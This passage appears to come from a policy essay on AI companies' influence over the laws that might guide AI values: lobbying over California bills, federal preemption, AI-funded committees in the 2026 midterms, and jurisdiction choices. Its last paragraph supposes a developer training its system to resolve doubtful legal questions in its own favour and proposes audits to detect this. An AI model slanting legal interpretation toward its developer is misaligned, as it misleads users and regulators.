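Law may not be the source of values for AI that is least exposed to private interests, but outsiders have ways to find and undo the influence. Congress removed rules that had protected truckers from competition, and the courts stopped North Carolina's dentists from shutting out rival teeth whiteners. Such remedies can take decades, but a person who objects to an AI company's specification has no court or election to turn to.

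### Lobbying over AI laws

AI developers are an organised interest with much at stake in the law. Kolt and colleagues worry about a circular process in which AI systems help write the laws that govern them, and compare it to regulatory capture. Companies can create a similar circle themselves by lobbying for the laws their systems will later follow.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required safety precautions from developers of the most powerful AI models and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, which Anthropic endorsed. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. We would expect this change if companies had weakened the law, but a panel of experts appointed by Newsom had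 also recommended an approach based on transparency, so we cannot tell from the outcome alone who caused it.

The main federal dispute is whether Congress should pass a single national law that overrides state AI laws. Much of the industry wants this, partly because one set of rules is easier to follow than fifty. A national law would also leave companies with only one legislature to persuade. In 2025 the House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. The ban had attracted months of public argument, but hardly anyone outside farming noticed that the same Act raised the support prices for sugar.

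### The 2026 midterm elections

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy in the November 2026 elections. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen and other technology executives | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
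| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's 85 per cent success rate overstates its influence because the group, like many donors, often backed likely winners, including many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. It did worse in races where its money might have mattered. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina (NDTV Profit gives a figure of more than $4.1 million). She lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that two Republicans in Montana and North Carolina also lost after the network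 spent more than $500,000 supporting them.

2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally, so these defeats do not clearly show that voters rejected the industry's money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. In one exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. It is less certain how much this affected their votes. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision, but pre-election polls had suggested that voters ranked the issue lower.

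The networks had already changed their tactics by then. According to The Intercept's analysis of campaign finance filings, reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two biggest AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Primaries are a sensible place to buy influence because fewer people vote in them and the winner in a safe district is almost certain to reach Congress. This fits the evidence that money and votes affect policy mainly by influencing who holds office.

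The best-known primary was in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, sought a Democratic nomination for the House. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost, so the side that spent less got the result it wanted. The money may have made little difference, as in most lobbying contests, but it could still frighten other legislators. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of acting on AI safety. If she is right, legislators facing competitive primaries should now propose fewer AI bills than similar colleagues in safe seats. The elections also gave legislators some reason to be less afraid, since Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress with Public First's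 help.

Anthropic, an AI company, is among Public First's main backers, so Public First's victories are not simply victories for the public over the industry. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules for safety reasons. It may also find them easier to comply with than a smaller rival would, as established paper mills did with pollution control. NDTV Profit notes that technology money largely funds both networks and that both promote AI. An AI system that learned its values from the resulting statutes might learn values that reflect the interests of whichever companies won.

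### How much of the law AI companies can shape

Most of the law that an AI agent would have to obey is much older than the AI industry. OpenAI and Anthropic had no part in making the rules against fraud, theft and extortion, and would find it hard to weaken them because other businesses rely on them too. New AI laws in California and New York borrow from this older law by describing some of the dangers of advanced AI as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The circular problem therefore mainly affects newer or unsettled subjects, such as copyright in training data, privacy and who pays when an agent causes harm. It would grow if legislatures began to write duties for AI systems themselves, a possibility O'Keefe and his co-authors discuss, because AI companies would then be the best-organised group affected by a new body of law.

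A developer may have more influence over how its system interprets the law than over the law itself. Kolt and colleagues point out that someone has to decide which jurisdiction's law an agent follows, such as the user's, the developer's or that of the country where the servers are. A company free to choose might pick the most lenient, as American banks have sometimes done with their regulators. It could also train its system to resolve doubtful questions of copyright or liability in its own favour, and no legislature would have voted on the result. Kolt and colleagues want companies to disclose these choices so that independent researchers can examine them. A researcher could then give the same doubtful cases to the system and to a panel of judges, and check whether the system's mistakes tended to benefit its developer.
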